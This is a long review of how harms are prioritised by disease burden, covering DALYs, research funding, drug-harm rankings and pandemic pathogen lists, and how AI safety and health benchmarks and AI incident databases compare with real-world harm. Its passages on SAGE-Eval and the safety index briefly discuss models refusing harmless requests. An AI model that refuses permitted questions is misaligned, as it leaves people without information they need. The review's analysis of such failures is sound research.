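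Judging whether a ratio is good value requires a threshold. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of malaria interventions using disability adjusted life years* describes a widely used rule from a WHO project, under which a measure is "very cost-effective" if averting a DALY costs less than the country's annual economic output per person, and "cost-effective" if it costs less than three times that. Every Senegalese package passes, and four of the five get the higher rating. The World Bank's 1993 thresholds, which *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* also applied, were $25 and $150. Even after adjusting for inflation, only two of the packages would meet the $150 threshold. For a ministry choosing between measures, ranking them is more useful than applying a rule that nearly all of them pass.

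Such studies sometimes calculate DALYs differently from burden tables. The pulse oximetry study, on a device that warns of low blood oxygen during surgery, counted 15.5 DALYs for each death avoided. The figure is so low partly because the researchers used actual local life expectancy and discounted future years by 3% a year, a common practice in economics. Discounting alone reduces 66 lost years to about 29. Someone who took the burden from one source and the cost per DALY from another could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

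### Disease Control Priorities

Disease Control Priorities, an international project, collects these ratios and uses them to advise poorer countries. *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness* explains how the researchers built the ranking for the third edition. They searched six areas of health for cost-effectiveness studies published in English between 2000 and mid-2013, and added surveys of experts and existing reviews. For most areas, they also graded the quality of each economic analysis against a checklist. They adjusted every cost to 2012 prices in the original currency, converted it to US dollars, and ranked the interventions by cost per DALY averted.

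The ranking draws on 149 studies, fewer than two for each measure on average. A measure's position may therefore depend on one trial in one country, where wages and the malaria season may differ from those elsewhere. However good a measure is, it cannot appear in the ranking if nobody has estimated its cost.

The project gives ministries more than a ranking. *Disease Control Priorities Third Edition Is Published* reports that the ninth and last volume, from December 2017, groups measures into packages of essential care that countries can introduce step by step. Because some governments could not afford the full package, there is also a cheaper "highest priority" package to start with.

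### How CHNRI ranks research questions

Cost per DALY works for measures that somebody has already tried. Research is harder to rank because nobody knows what it will find. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a method for this between 2005 and 2007, when a panel of 15 experts met 12 times with World Bank funding, according to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* counts more than 200 published studies in which governments, funders and international organisations have since used the method.

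*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* sets out the stages. Investors and policymakers first decide which health problem to address, whose health to consider, over how many years, and how much risk they are willing to take. Technical experts then list possible research questions and score them against several criteria. A wider group of stakeholders decides how much each criterion should count. Finally, the organisers compute the scores and discuss how far the experts agreed.

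There are five standard criteria, which *Prioritising communicable disease research in Afghanistan* lists:

- answerability;
- effectiveness;
- deliverability;
- maximum potential to reduce the burden of disease;
- effect on equity.

Organisers can change them. The advisers in Afghanistan ranked 13 candidate criteria and kept the top five.

Each criterion has several questions, usually three. Under answerability, for instance, experts say whether a study could get ethical approval without major concerns. They answer 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if they are informed but undecided, and leave the question blank if they don't know enough. A research question's score on a criterion is the average of the answers received, so a blank does not count as a no. The overall score is the weighted average of its criterion scores.

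As with safety benchmarks, changing the weights can reverse the ranking. A study on training midwives to revive newborns might rank above a search for a new drug if all criteria have equal weight, but below it if the stakeholders put half the weight on burden reduction.

It makes sense to have experts score the ideas and an outside group set the weights. *Research Options for Controlling Zoonotic Disease in India, 2010–2015* explains that having many scorers dilutes any one person's bias, and that the outside group brings in the values of the wider society. Still, the scores record how optimistic experts are about an idea, and experts can share misplaced optimism.

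### Does research money follow burden?

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) examined whether burden guides spending at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. They compared what the NIH spent on 29 conditions in 1996 with several measures of their burden in 1994. The number of people with a condition was unrelated to funding, and deaths were only weakly related. DALYs were most closely related but explained only 39% of the variation in funding.

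Congress had already asked for a review of how the NIH set its priorities, and the reviewers had recommended more attention to burden. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) repeated the analysis in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* to see whether anything had changed. They compared 2006 funding for 29 conditions with 2004 burden, because officials could only use figures available when they made their decisions. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding. A condition with twice the DALYs of another received 37% more money on average, but would have received 100% more if funding were proportional to DALYs. Deaths had no statistically significant association with funding.

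AIDS received $2.9 billion in research money, about $2.5 billion more than its DALYs predicted. Depression had the highest burden of the 29 conditions and received $335 million, $719 million less than predicted. That is about $5,000 per DALY for AIDS and $73 for depression. Injuries and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease also received far less than predicted. World burden explained the pattern no better than American burden did. Adding the income of disease charities raised the explained share to 41%, which suggests that public campaigning has some influence, although charities may also form around diseases that researchers already study.

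*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that past funding predicted a disease's current funding better than any measure of health did. Across 46 diseases, burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Diseases whose burden grew between those years did not reliably gain funding. Self-harm was a partial exception to the stagnation in funding. The amount it received more than doubled, but only to $117 million, although it accounted for 1.7% of US DALYs.

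Once Ballreich and colleagues accounted for past funding, burden was no longer a statistically significant predictor of funding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model included burden in both 2008 and 2019, and the two are so similar that their effects are hard to separate. Funding's lack of response to changes in burden is more convincing.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, report a far weaker link. Over 13 years of data between 1994 and 2019, DALYs explained an average of 13% of the variation in funding when HIV was excluded and close to none when it was included. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they are based on raw percentages rather than logarithms, so one heavily funded disease can dominate the result. The paper does identify a clear case of funding decided on grounds other than burden. The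 match between funding and burden worsened after 2016 because Congress sharply increased spending on Alzheimer's disease, whose share of the burden had hardly changed.

None of this proves that the NIH wastes its money. As *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* points out, the agency also considers scientific opportunity and the balance of its portfolio, so its funding shouldn't be expected to match burden exactly. HIV research has also helped with other diseases, including hepatitis C. If the goal is to avert burden, a dollar should go where it will prevent the most illness, which may not be where illness is greatest. But scientific opportunity is unlikely to have stayed in the same places for 11 years. Ballreich and colleagues think a more likely reason is that the people and laboratories already working on a disease argue for keeping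 its funding.

### The dispute over ranking drugs by harm

Drug law is the closest precedent for an argument about harm categories set by policy. British law sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. In *Drug harms in the UK*, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) asked how well these classes match the harm the drugs do.

A group of drug experts met for one day in June 2010 and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria concern harm to users, such as death, dependence and loss of relationships. Seven concern harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, a score of 0 meant no harm, and a score of 50 was supposed to mean half as much harm as the worst drug.

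The experts then had to make the criteria comparable, because a score of 100 for environmental damage is not as bad as 100 for deaths. They used swing weighting. For each criterion, they considered the difference between no harm and the harm of the worst drug, and asked "how much do you care about that difference?" They judged that the swing in deaths from a drug's own toxicity mattered 80% as much as the swing in deaths from related causes, such as road accidents and infections. When all the weights are rescaled to add up to 100, these two criteria have weights of 5.1 and 6.4. Economic cost has the largest weight, 12.8. A drug's overall score is the weighted average of its 16 scores.

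| Drug | Overall harm score | UK legal class in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | None |
| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | None |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| GHB (a sedative) | 19 | C |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |

The correlation between the scores and the legal classes was 0.04, which is practically no relation.

The scores agreed fairly well with outside data where Nutt and colleagues could check them. For five drugs, the lethality scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with fatality statistics. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that no such check exists for the weights, so they could only test how far the weights would have to move to change the ranking. Heroin would overtake alcohol only if the weight on one of the two kinds of death rose by more than 15 points out of 100.

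Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) rejected this approach entirely in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They argued that weights express values, so scientists have no special authority to set them for the electorate. This objection applies even if the ranking stays the same under all the weights the experts tried, because people with quite different values might choose weights well outside that range.

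They also objected that the score measures harm to users mostly per person, but harm to others mostly for the whole country. Tobacco and GHB were rated about equally harmful per user, and their overall scores were 26 and 19. Yet Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users, so hardly anyone would believe that tobacco does only a third more damage in total. Phillips, who helped run the British study, later told an American panel that the experts in earlier rankings had also considered the number of users. The 2010 text supports the critics, because it mentions the number of users only for harm to others.

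A deeper objection is that a drug's legal status affects how much harm it does. Alcohol does so much damage partly because it is legal and therefore widely used, while some of the damage from methamphetamine comes from crude illegal laboratories that would disappear if companies could make it legally. Caulkins and colleagues concluded that alcohol's score of 72 and ecstasy's 9 do not show that the law has them the wrong way round. A government needs to compare the harm from a drug under one law with the harm from the same drug under another, which applies the reasoning behind avertable burden to prohibition. Nutt and colleagues had listed the influence of legal status among their study's limitations, but they still treated the mismatch between the scores and the legal classification as evidence against the classification.

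Adding up the criteria is also a problem, because the danger comes from people wanting a substance that does damage, and a weighted sum misses that combination. A substance that people cannot give up is of little concern if it does no damage, as with water, and so is a deadly one that nobody wants, such as arsenic. Caulkins and colleagues proposed a table with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under the proposed change, so that policymakers could do the weighing themselves.

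Nutt replied that the model "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful" (Medical Xpress, 2011). He added that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to one point on a scale whenever they put it in a class. This fairly answers the complaint about single numbers, since legal classification also involves weighting harms, and nobody has published those weights. However, the model still mixes individual harm with total harm.

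Researchers have since repeated the ranking elsewhere. Alcohol came first in studies covering the European Union, Australia and New Zealand. In the United States, Broman, Davis and colleagues had 17 experts score 19 drugs on 18 criteria (*US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, 2026). Fentanyl came first with 90, ahead of methamphetamine (84), crack (83) and heroin (82). The correlation between these scores and the federal legal schedules was −0.26, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few drugs. The schedules also take medical use into account, so fentanyl, which hospitals need, is in a less restrictive schedule than LSD. A legal category can differ from a harm ranking because legislators ignored the evidence, or because they were deciding something other than how harmful each drug is.

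### Threats that have caused little burden so far

Public health also uses priority lists that give little weight to present burden. For example, WHO keeps a list of pathogens that need research before the next epidemic. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how 24 experts revised this list in January 2017. The experts scored newly proposed diseases from 0 to 1,000, with 0 for a disease that has no epidemic potential or already has effective countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. They then ranked a shortlist of 13 diseases on weighted criteria, including how easily each spreads between people. Six diseases were clearly ahead, but the scores of the others overlapped so much that the experts held another discussion and vote.

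For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens. They asked whether each could cause an international emergency, given its transmission, virulence and the available countermeasures. The resulting list differs from a ranking by burden. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year but is not on the list. WHO rates the hepatitis B family as low risk because a vaccine exists, and gives the herpesviruses the same rating although they cause "very important diseases". Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* explains that Nipah virus is a priority because it is deadly and has no treatment, although it has killed only some hundreds of people.

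Other programmes deal with tuberculosis, so WHO does not neglect it by leaving it off the list. The list is meant only to direct research towards epidemics that the world is not ready for, and a ranking by DALYs would serve that purpose badly.

Without case counts, priorities depend more on expert judgement. Si Mehand and colleagues noticed that the diseases with the most support in 2017 had all caused major outbreaks recently, and suspected recall bias. WHO's 2024 document compares the problem to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp. It therefore recommends research on every family of viruses, and on "prototype" pathogens whose vaccines might be adapted to their relatives.

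The precaution soon proved relevant. The 2024 list includes the Zaire and Sudan species of ebolavirus but not a third species, Bundibugyo. On 31 July 2026, WHO advisers met to assess candidate vaccines against a fast-moving Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (WHO, 2026).

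## How far do present tests depart from the pattern of real-world harm?

A precise answer would require figures for how much harm AI models do in each category, which nobody has. Researchers have instead made rougher comparisons. In AI safety, they have compared test scores with how often people send each kind of harmful request. In medicine, they have compared the questions in AI tests with the reasons people see a doctor and the diseases they die of.

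### What safety benchmarks measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that mentioned benchmarks together with words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They discarded irrelevant papers by hand and analysed the rest in batches. New kinds of method stopped appearing after 160 benchmarks, but they continued to 210 to make sure.

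This stopping rule is common in interview research. It is good for finding every type of benchmark but does not produce a random sample, so the percentages are approximate. Yu and colleagues call them indicative trends. They also define safety broadly enough to include tests of fairness and privacy.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks that researchers already understand, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new versions of a known risk, for example by automatically varying prompts that trick a model into misbehaving. Five cover problems that are well documented in other fields but rarely tested as safety risks, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. A model can't score badly on a harm that a benchmark has no prompts for, so the results don't show which harms the benchmark has left out.

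Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) measure safety mainly or entirely by the share of answers that pass or fail. This scoring gives a crude insult the same weight as instructions for suicide. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those justify their scale with prior research, industry standards or usage policies.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

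A failure rate for one category can be turned into a rough estimate of how often users receive harmful content. Yu and colleagues start with a model's refusal rates on AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark built from laws and company policies. Subtracting a refusal rate from 1 gives the share of harmful requests that the model answers. They then multiply this by the share of real requests that fall into the category, which they take from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations:

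estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

For the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the calculation gives these results, converted here to a rate per million requests.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests in WildChat | Exposures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 65.3% | 5.93% | 20,600 |
| Violence and extremism | 68.2% | 0.79% | 2,500 |
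| Hate and toxicity | 86.0% | 0.14% | 200 |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 0.05% | 80 |

The model refuses sexual and violent requests at nearly the same rate, but users receive sexual content about eight times as often as violent content because they ask for it far more often.

Adding up the reweighted categories can reverse the ranking of models, although Yu and colleagues say the reweighting leaves it unchanged. Their claim holds within a category, where the reweighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all AIR-Bench prompts and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 71%. Over the four categories in the table, however, the total is about 20,000 exposures per million requests for Opus and about 13,700 for Llama. Llama's total is lower because it refused sexual requests more often.

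Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat suffers from sampling bias and other limits on its validity. They offer the results as evidence that even crude data on frequency can change what a score means, not as precise estimates of risk. The main contrast would survive a large error, since sexual requests would still lead to twice as many exposures as violent ones if they were only a quarter as common as in WildChat. The method also assumes that a model responds to real requests as it does to benchmark prompts, which may be more blunt or more devious than what people normally write.

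A more basic problem is that exposure counts don't measure harm. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo imply about 260 exposures to sexual content for every exposure to self-harm content, and many of the sexual exposures may be stories that an adult wanted to read. A test maker who allocated prompts by exposure would almost stop testing for self-harm. The two categories deserve equal attention only if a bad answer about self-harm does about 260 times as much damage as unwanted sexual content, and it could easily do more.

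Yu and colleagues therefore propose multiplying failure rate, prevalence and severity. They illustrate this with copyright, where court awards can be used to measure severity in dollars. GPT-4 Turbo produced protected text in only 0.6% of attempts to extract it. They had no figure for how many attempts to trick a model concern copyright, so they used the frequency of all such attempts, about 1% of conversations. For a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year, they estimate a legal cost of about $10,000 a year.

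A second example covers American teenagers who ask AI models for help with their mental health. Yu and colleagues chose this group partly because burden research finds that adolescents in North America have the highest burden of depressive disorders of any region. They start from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for such advice, assume how many times a month they do so, and divide the conversations among platforms and problems. They give each test scenario a severity between 0 and 1, using a clinical scale that experts converted into numbers. The last factor is how far the model's answer falls short of good counselling.

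In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, 12.5% of the answers from each of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 fell below the "good" mark, so an ordinary benchmark would have scored the two models equally. Yet the estimated burden was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the estimate used a 59% share of use for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude.

This is close to the weak form of the proposal, in which burden informs the weights, but it covers only one group of users and does not measure burden in DALYs. Yu and colleagues say that the result is useful for setting priorities but does not estimate how many teenagers come to harm. The result also relies on another AI model to judge the answers. In a check of only 30 items, that model agreed exactly with an expert on 77%.

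### Which patients appear in health benchmarks

Health benchmarks are easier to compare with real needs because their questions often name a disease. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined six public benchmarks with 20,034 queries. Removing those from health professionals left 18,707 from consumers. GPT-5.2 labelled most of the queries by topic, purpose and type of patient. Two doctors checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

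Only 4.6% of the queries concerned people over 65 and 6.4% concerned children. In the United States, people over 65 see a doctor more than three times as often as those aged 18 to 44. The figure for older people is probably too low, since the researchers could identify older patients only from clues in the query. A 70-year-old who asked about a painkiller without mentioning her age would count as a standard adult.

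Malaria appeared in 39 queries (0.21%) and tuberculosis in 25 (0.13%), though together they kill more than 1.8 million people a year. Over 96% of the queries were in English, and a test meant for American consumers may reasonably contain little about malaria. But a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a chatbot is ready for patients in Nigeria.

Rajkomar and colleagues compared their counts mainly with visits to American doctors. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of queries but the main reason for 39% of visits, and prevention accounted for 2.7% of queries and 23% of visits. But people may use chatbots and doctors for different things. A patient with stable blood pressure might see a doctor for a repeat prescription, which a chatbot cannot write.

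The same counts can be set beside the GBD estimates for 2023.

| Condition | Share of benchmark queries | Share of world DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Depression | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Self-harm and suicidal thoughts | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Many queries name no disease, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the mismatch is much smaller than for malaria, and benchmark makers have not neglected anxiety. Coverage of self-harm looks worse given the types of test used. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a collection of medical forum posts, and only 9 from the newer benchmarks based on conversations or data from wearable devices. A model could do well on the forum posts without being tested on an extended conversation with a suicidal person.

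Rajkomar and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether models perform worse on the missing topics. They propose that every health benchmark come with a published profile of its queries, much as researchers report who took part in a clinical trial.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted 56 medical benchmarks by the chapters of ICD-11, WHO's international classification of diseases. Diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue appeared in 16 benchmarks, skin diseases in 15, respiratory diseases in 14 and cancers in 13. They found no benchmark for the chapter on conditions that begin around birth, although neonatal disorders, which largely match that chapter, rank second in the world by burden.

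Benchmark coverage probably doesn't match disease burden because some diseases are easier to test than others. Chen and colleagues point out that the best-covered diseases have plenty of public X-rays, scans and tissue slides, which researchers can use to build tests with clear right answers. Depression and anxiety are harder to test because diagnosis depends on interviews and a patient's history. The mismatch is probably less complete than it appears from the number of benchmarks, since a benchmark made of general medical exam questions may include some on newborns. Counting benchmarks also gives a test with fifty questions on a disease the same weight as one with five thousand.

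### Data and tests chosen by health priorities

At least one developer has used disease burden to choose data for a medical model. *Introducing L2M3, A Multilingual Medical Large Language Model to Advance Health Equity* (Gangavarapu, 2024) describes a system for community health workers in poorer countries. Gangavarapu selected training and validation data related to three leading causes of DALYs: ischaemic heart disease, lower respiratory infections and neonatal care. This reduced the training examples in the largest set of medical conversations from 1.1 million to 420,000.

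The choice suits a health worker who sees many newborns and few rare diseases. But the validation data went through the same filter, so good results on them would not show that the model can handle a snakebite or a case of malaria. The top three can also change. In GBD's 2023 ranking, stroke is ahead of lower respiratory infections. L2M3 is an early example of using DALYs to select data for a language model, but the purpose was to make the model useful for common diseases, not to choose categories for a safety test.

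Tests can also be built from public agencies' warnings. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) turned 104 safety facts from reputable organisations into 10,428 test scenarios, about 100 for each fact. In one, a parent plans to pack melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and asks what else would go well with them. The model should first warn that a baby can choke on melon balls, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on only 58% of the facts. That model is now several generations old, so the figure should not be taken to describe current models. More capable models and those trained with more computing power did only slightly better, which suggested that scale alone would not solve the problem.

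No usage policy forbids a question about a baby's lunch, and the parent has no bad intentions, so a test based on refusals would miss this danger. Refusing would not help the parent either. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), which uses the same test, explains that a refusal "leaves the user uninformed about the safety risk". A companion set of harmless questions shows whether a model applies a safety fact sensibly or has just learned to refuse.

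SAGE-Eval is closer to everyday injuries than most safety benchmarks, but it does not weight its facts by burden. An agency may issue a warning because a danger is easy to avoid, even if it kills few people. If each fact counts equally, a rare kind of choking can affect the score as much as a common medication error.

### One hazard list beside the burden table

MLCommons' *AILuminate* benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines what makes an answer unacceptable in each of its 12 hazard categories, in enough detail to compare with GBD line by line. The table sets those definitions beside some GBD causes of lost health and the risk factors that contribute to them. The figures in brackets are world DALYs in 2023.

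| GBD cause or risk factor | In AILuminate | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (35.2 million) | Covered | Answers that enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| Interpersonal violence (30.2 million) | Covered | Answers that do the same for murder, assault, child abuse and other violent crimes |
| Drug use | Partly covered | Unlawfully making or using regulated substances, but not dependence on a prescribed drug |
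| Heart disease (193 million) | Partly covered | Medical advice without a disclaimer |
| Depression and anxiety (111 million) | Partly covered | Medical advice without a disclaimer, but not conversations that make a user feel worse |
| Alcohol | Absent | No category names it |
| Tobacco | Absent | The self-harm rules explicitly allow encouragement to smoke |
| Diet | Absent | Disordered eating counts as self-harm, but no category names an ordinary unhealthy diet |

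The self-harm category allows encouragement to smoke because it covers only acts intended to hurt oneself, and people generally smoke for the nicotine. This is a sensible definition of self-harm, but no other category fully covers the health effects of smoking. The rules on specialised advice partly cover alcohol and tobacco, because an answer can fail if it calls a dangerous activity categorically safe. A model that described smoking as harmless might therefore break those rules.

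"Partly covered" overstates how well present tests address heart disease. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check whether medical advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. An answer passes if it tells a user with crushing chest pain that he probably has indigestion and should consult a professional, while sound advice to call an ambulance could fail for lack of a disclaimer. Annotators need no medical training to apply this rule, which presumably makes grading more consistent, but the resulting score is a poor measure of the danger to a patient.

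The number of prompts per category is also unrelated to burden. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, so defamation gets as many as suicide and self-harm. If the four subjects under specialised advice have equal shares, medical advice accounts for about 2% of all prompts.

The taxonomy from Ghosh and colleagues classifies the content of answers. They did not aim to measure burden, and they state that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A test of single answers also cannot capture harms that build up over weeks, and MLCommons still limits its main safety benchmark to one prompt and one response.

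The newest indexes have not extended their coverage to the rest of the burden table. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. The company chose to start with harms that are almost universally condemned, have no legitimate use and are of most concern to its industry partners. These include self-harm, child safety, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests in the same areas, so a model cannot get the top score by refusing everything.

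Those criteria make refusals easier to grade. But they exclude alcohol, tobacco and diet, however much illness these cause, because questions about them nearly always have a legitimate use. A person who asks how much wine is safe with a new medicine needs a correct answer, and a refusal could leave her worse off. Artificial Analysis plans to add harms that depend more on judgement and context in later versions.

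A test can depart from the total burden of disease and still match the harm that AI does. If chatbots led no one to smoke, tobacco would deserve no prompts, however large the burden of smoking. If AI models accounted for one part in 10,000 of the burden of self-harm, bad advice about heart disease would do equal damage by accounting for one part in 55,000 of the burden of heart disease, which is about 5.5 times as large. Which of the two deserves more prompts therefore depends on AI's share of each burden.

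## What records of AI harm exist, and what do they miss?

To estimate AI's share of a burden, researchers need evidence of people harmed by AI systems. Hospital records and death registers rarely contain it, because doctors have no routine way to record that a patient followed a chatbot's advice. Most public evidence comes from databases of AI incidents, which are events where an AI system is said to have caused or contributed to harm. These databases rely mainly on news reports, and although they help researchers learn what can go wrong, they are a poor guide to how often it does.

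### Two databases built on news reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project, has collected reports of incidents since November 2020. Volunteers submit news articles, and occasionally court filings or social media posts. Editors group submissions about the same event into one entry. They accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harm.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Just 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors who described their habits submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching for incidents, so the database's contents partly reflect what a small group of people read.

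The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic alternative. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the groups that mention AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly have followed) and unrelated events. They classify around ten of the about 1,000 AI-related events each day as incidents or hazards.

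By mid-2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It has six times as many incidents as the AIID, partly because it counts some of them repeatedly. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so it will probably count a lawsuit six months later as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three separate cases remained.

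The AIID has the opposite problem, because one entry may cover thousands of people. The same search found two AIID entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But two of the twelve concerned large numbers of users or chatbots, and a language model estimated that all twelve together described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold.

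In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, checked whether each OECD record involved actual harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed months earlier.

### Which harms make the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise that an AI system was involved. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases reaching each of these six stages passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

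Some AI harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. Records will probably include a shocking reply from an American chatbot, or a pedestrian's death caused by a self-driving car. They will probably miss the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because its victims may never learn why a bank turned them down and journalists may never write about it.

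Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the mix of incidents in the AIID may not reflect how common each type is, because journalists favour striking events and topics already under debate. Incident records can also miss harms that never take the form of an event, such as the effect of AI companions on people's other relationships. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same difficulty capturing dependence on chatbots and long-term emotional distress. Its accounts all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child.

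Records also arrive late. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and its date in the database, among incidents where they knew both dates. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was 485 days or more. Recent months can therefore look safer than they were.

These gaps matter less for listing harms than for weighting them, because the number of news stories about a harm doesn't show how common it is. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* rightly treats the monitor's data as shares of media coverage rather than as rates of harm.

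### The missing denominator

Three quantities determine how many incidents a database records:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that 10 in every million lead to harm, and that journalists report 2% of the harms. The database gains 20 incidents. The next year there are 300 million conversations, only 5 in every million lead to harm, and journalists, now more interested, report 4%. The database gains 60 incidents. The recorded count has tripled, although each conversation is half as dangerous as before and the true number of harms has risen only from 1,000 to 1,500. (All these figures are invented.)

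Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, attributes part of the increase to closer media scrutiny. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines AI from an insurer's point of view, notes that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Because the share of harms that journalists report can rise or fall, multiplying every year's count by the same number would not correct the counts.

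The recorded count alone is not enough to estimate burden, which requires the total number of harms (1,000 and then 1,500 in the example). Developers also can't use it alone to tell whether a model is getting safer, because that requires the number of harms per use.

### Self-driving cars as a check on the news

California offers a rare chance to compare news reports with an official register. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and, each year, how many miles their cars drove themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025.

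In a typical month, the AIID had zero to four incidents, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so a month with many collisions was hardly more likely than any other to have many AIID incidents. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

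Abraham and colleagues then tried to classify how AI incidents were changing over time, which is less demanding than counting them. During an epidemic, health agencies often cannot say exactly how many people are ill, but they can say whether the disease is spreading, stable or declining. The researchers defined six similar phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned a phase to every month, once using the AIID data and once using the DMV data.

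The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. (The paper counts 85 shared months, although its dates span 74.)

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of months. Those months fell in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which the DMV data never produced. In the remaining months, the sources agreed about a third of the time, more than the fifth or so expected by chance but too little for a regulator to rely on.

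News coverage can make a harm seem to be increasing when it is falling. Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none. But self-driving car incidents in the AIID rose over the following months because the story drew so much coverage, although the rise was not statistically significant.

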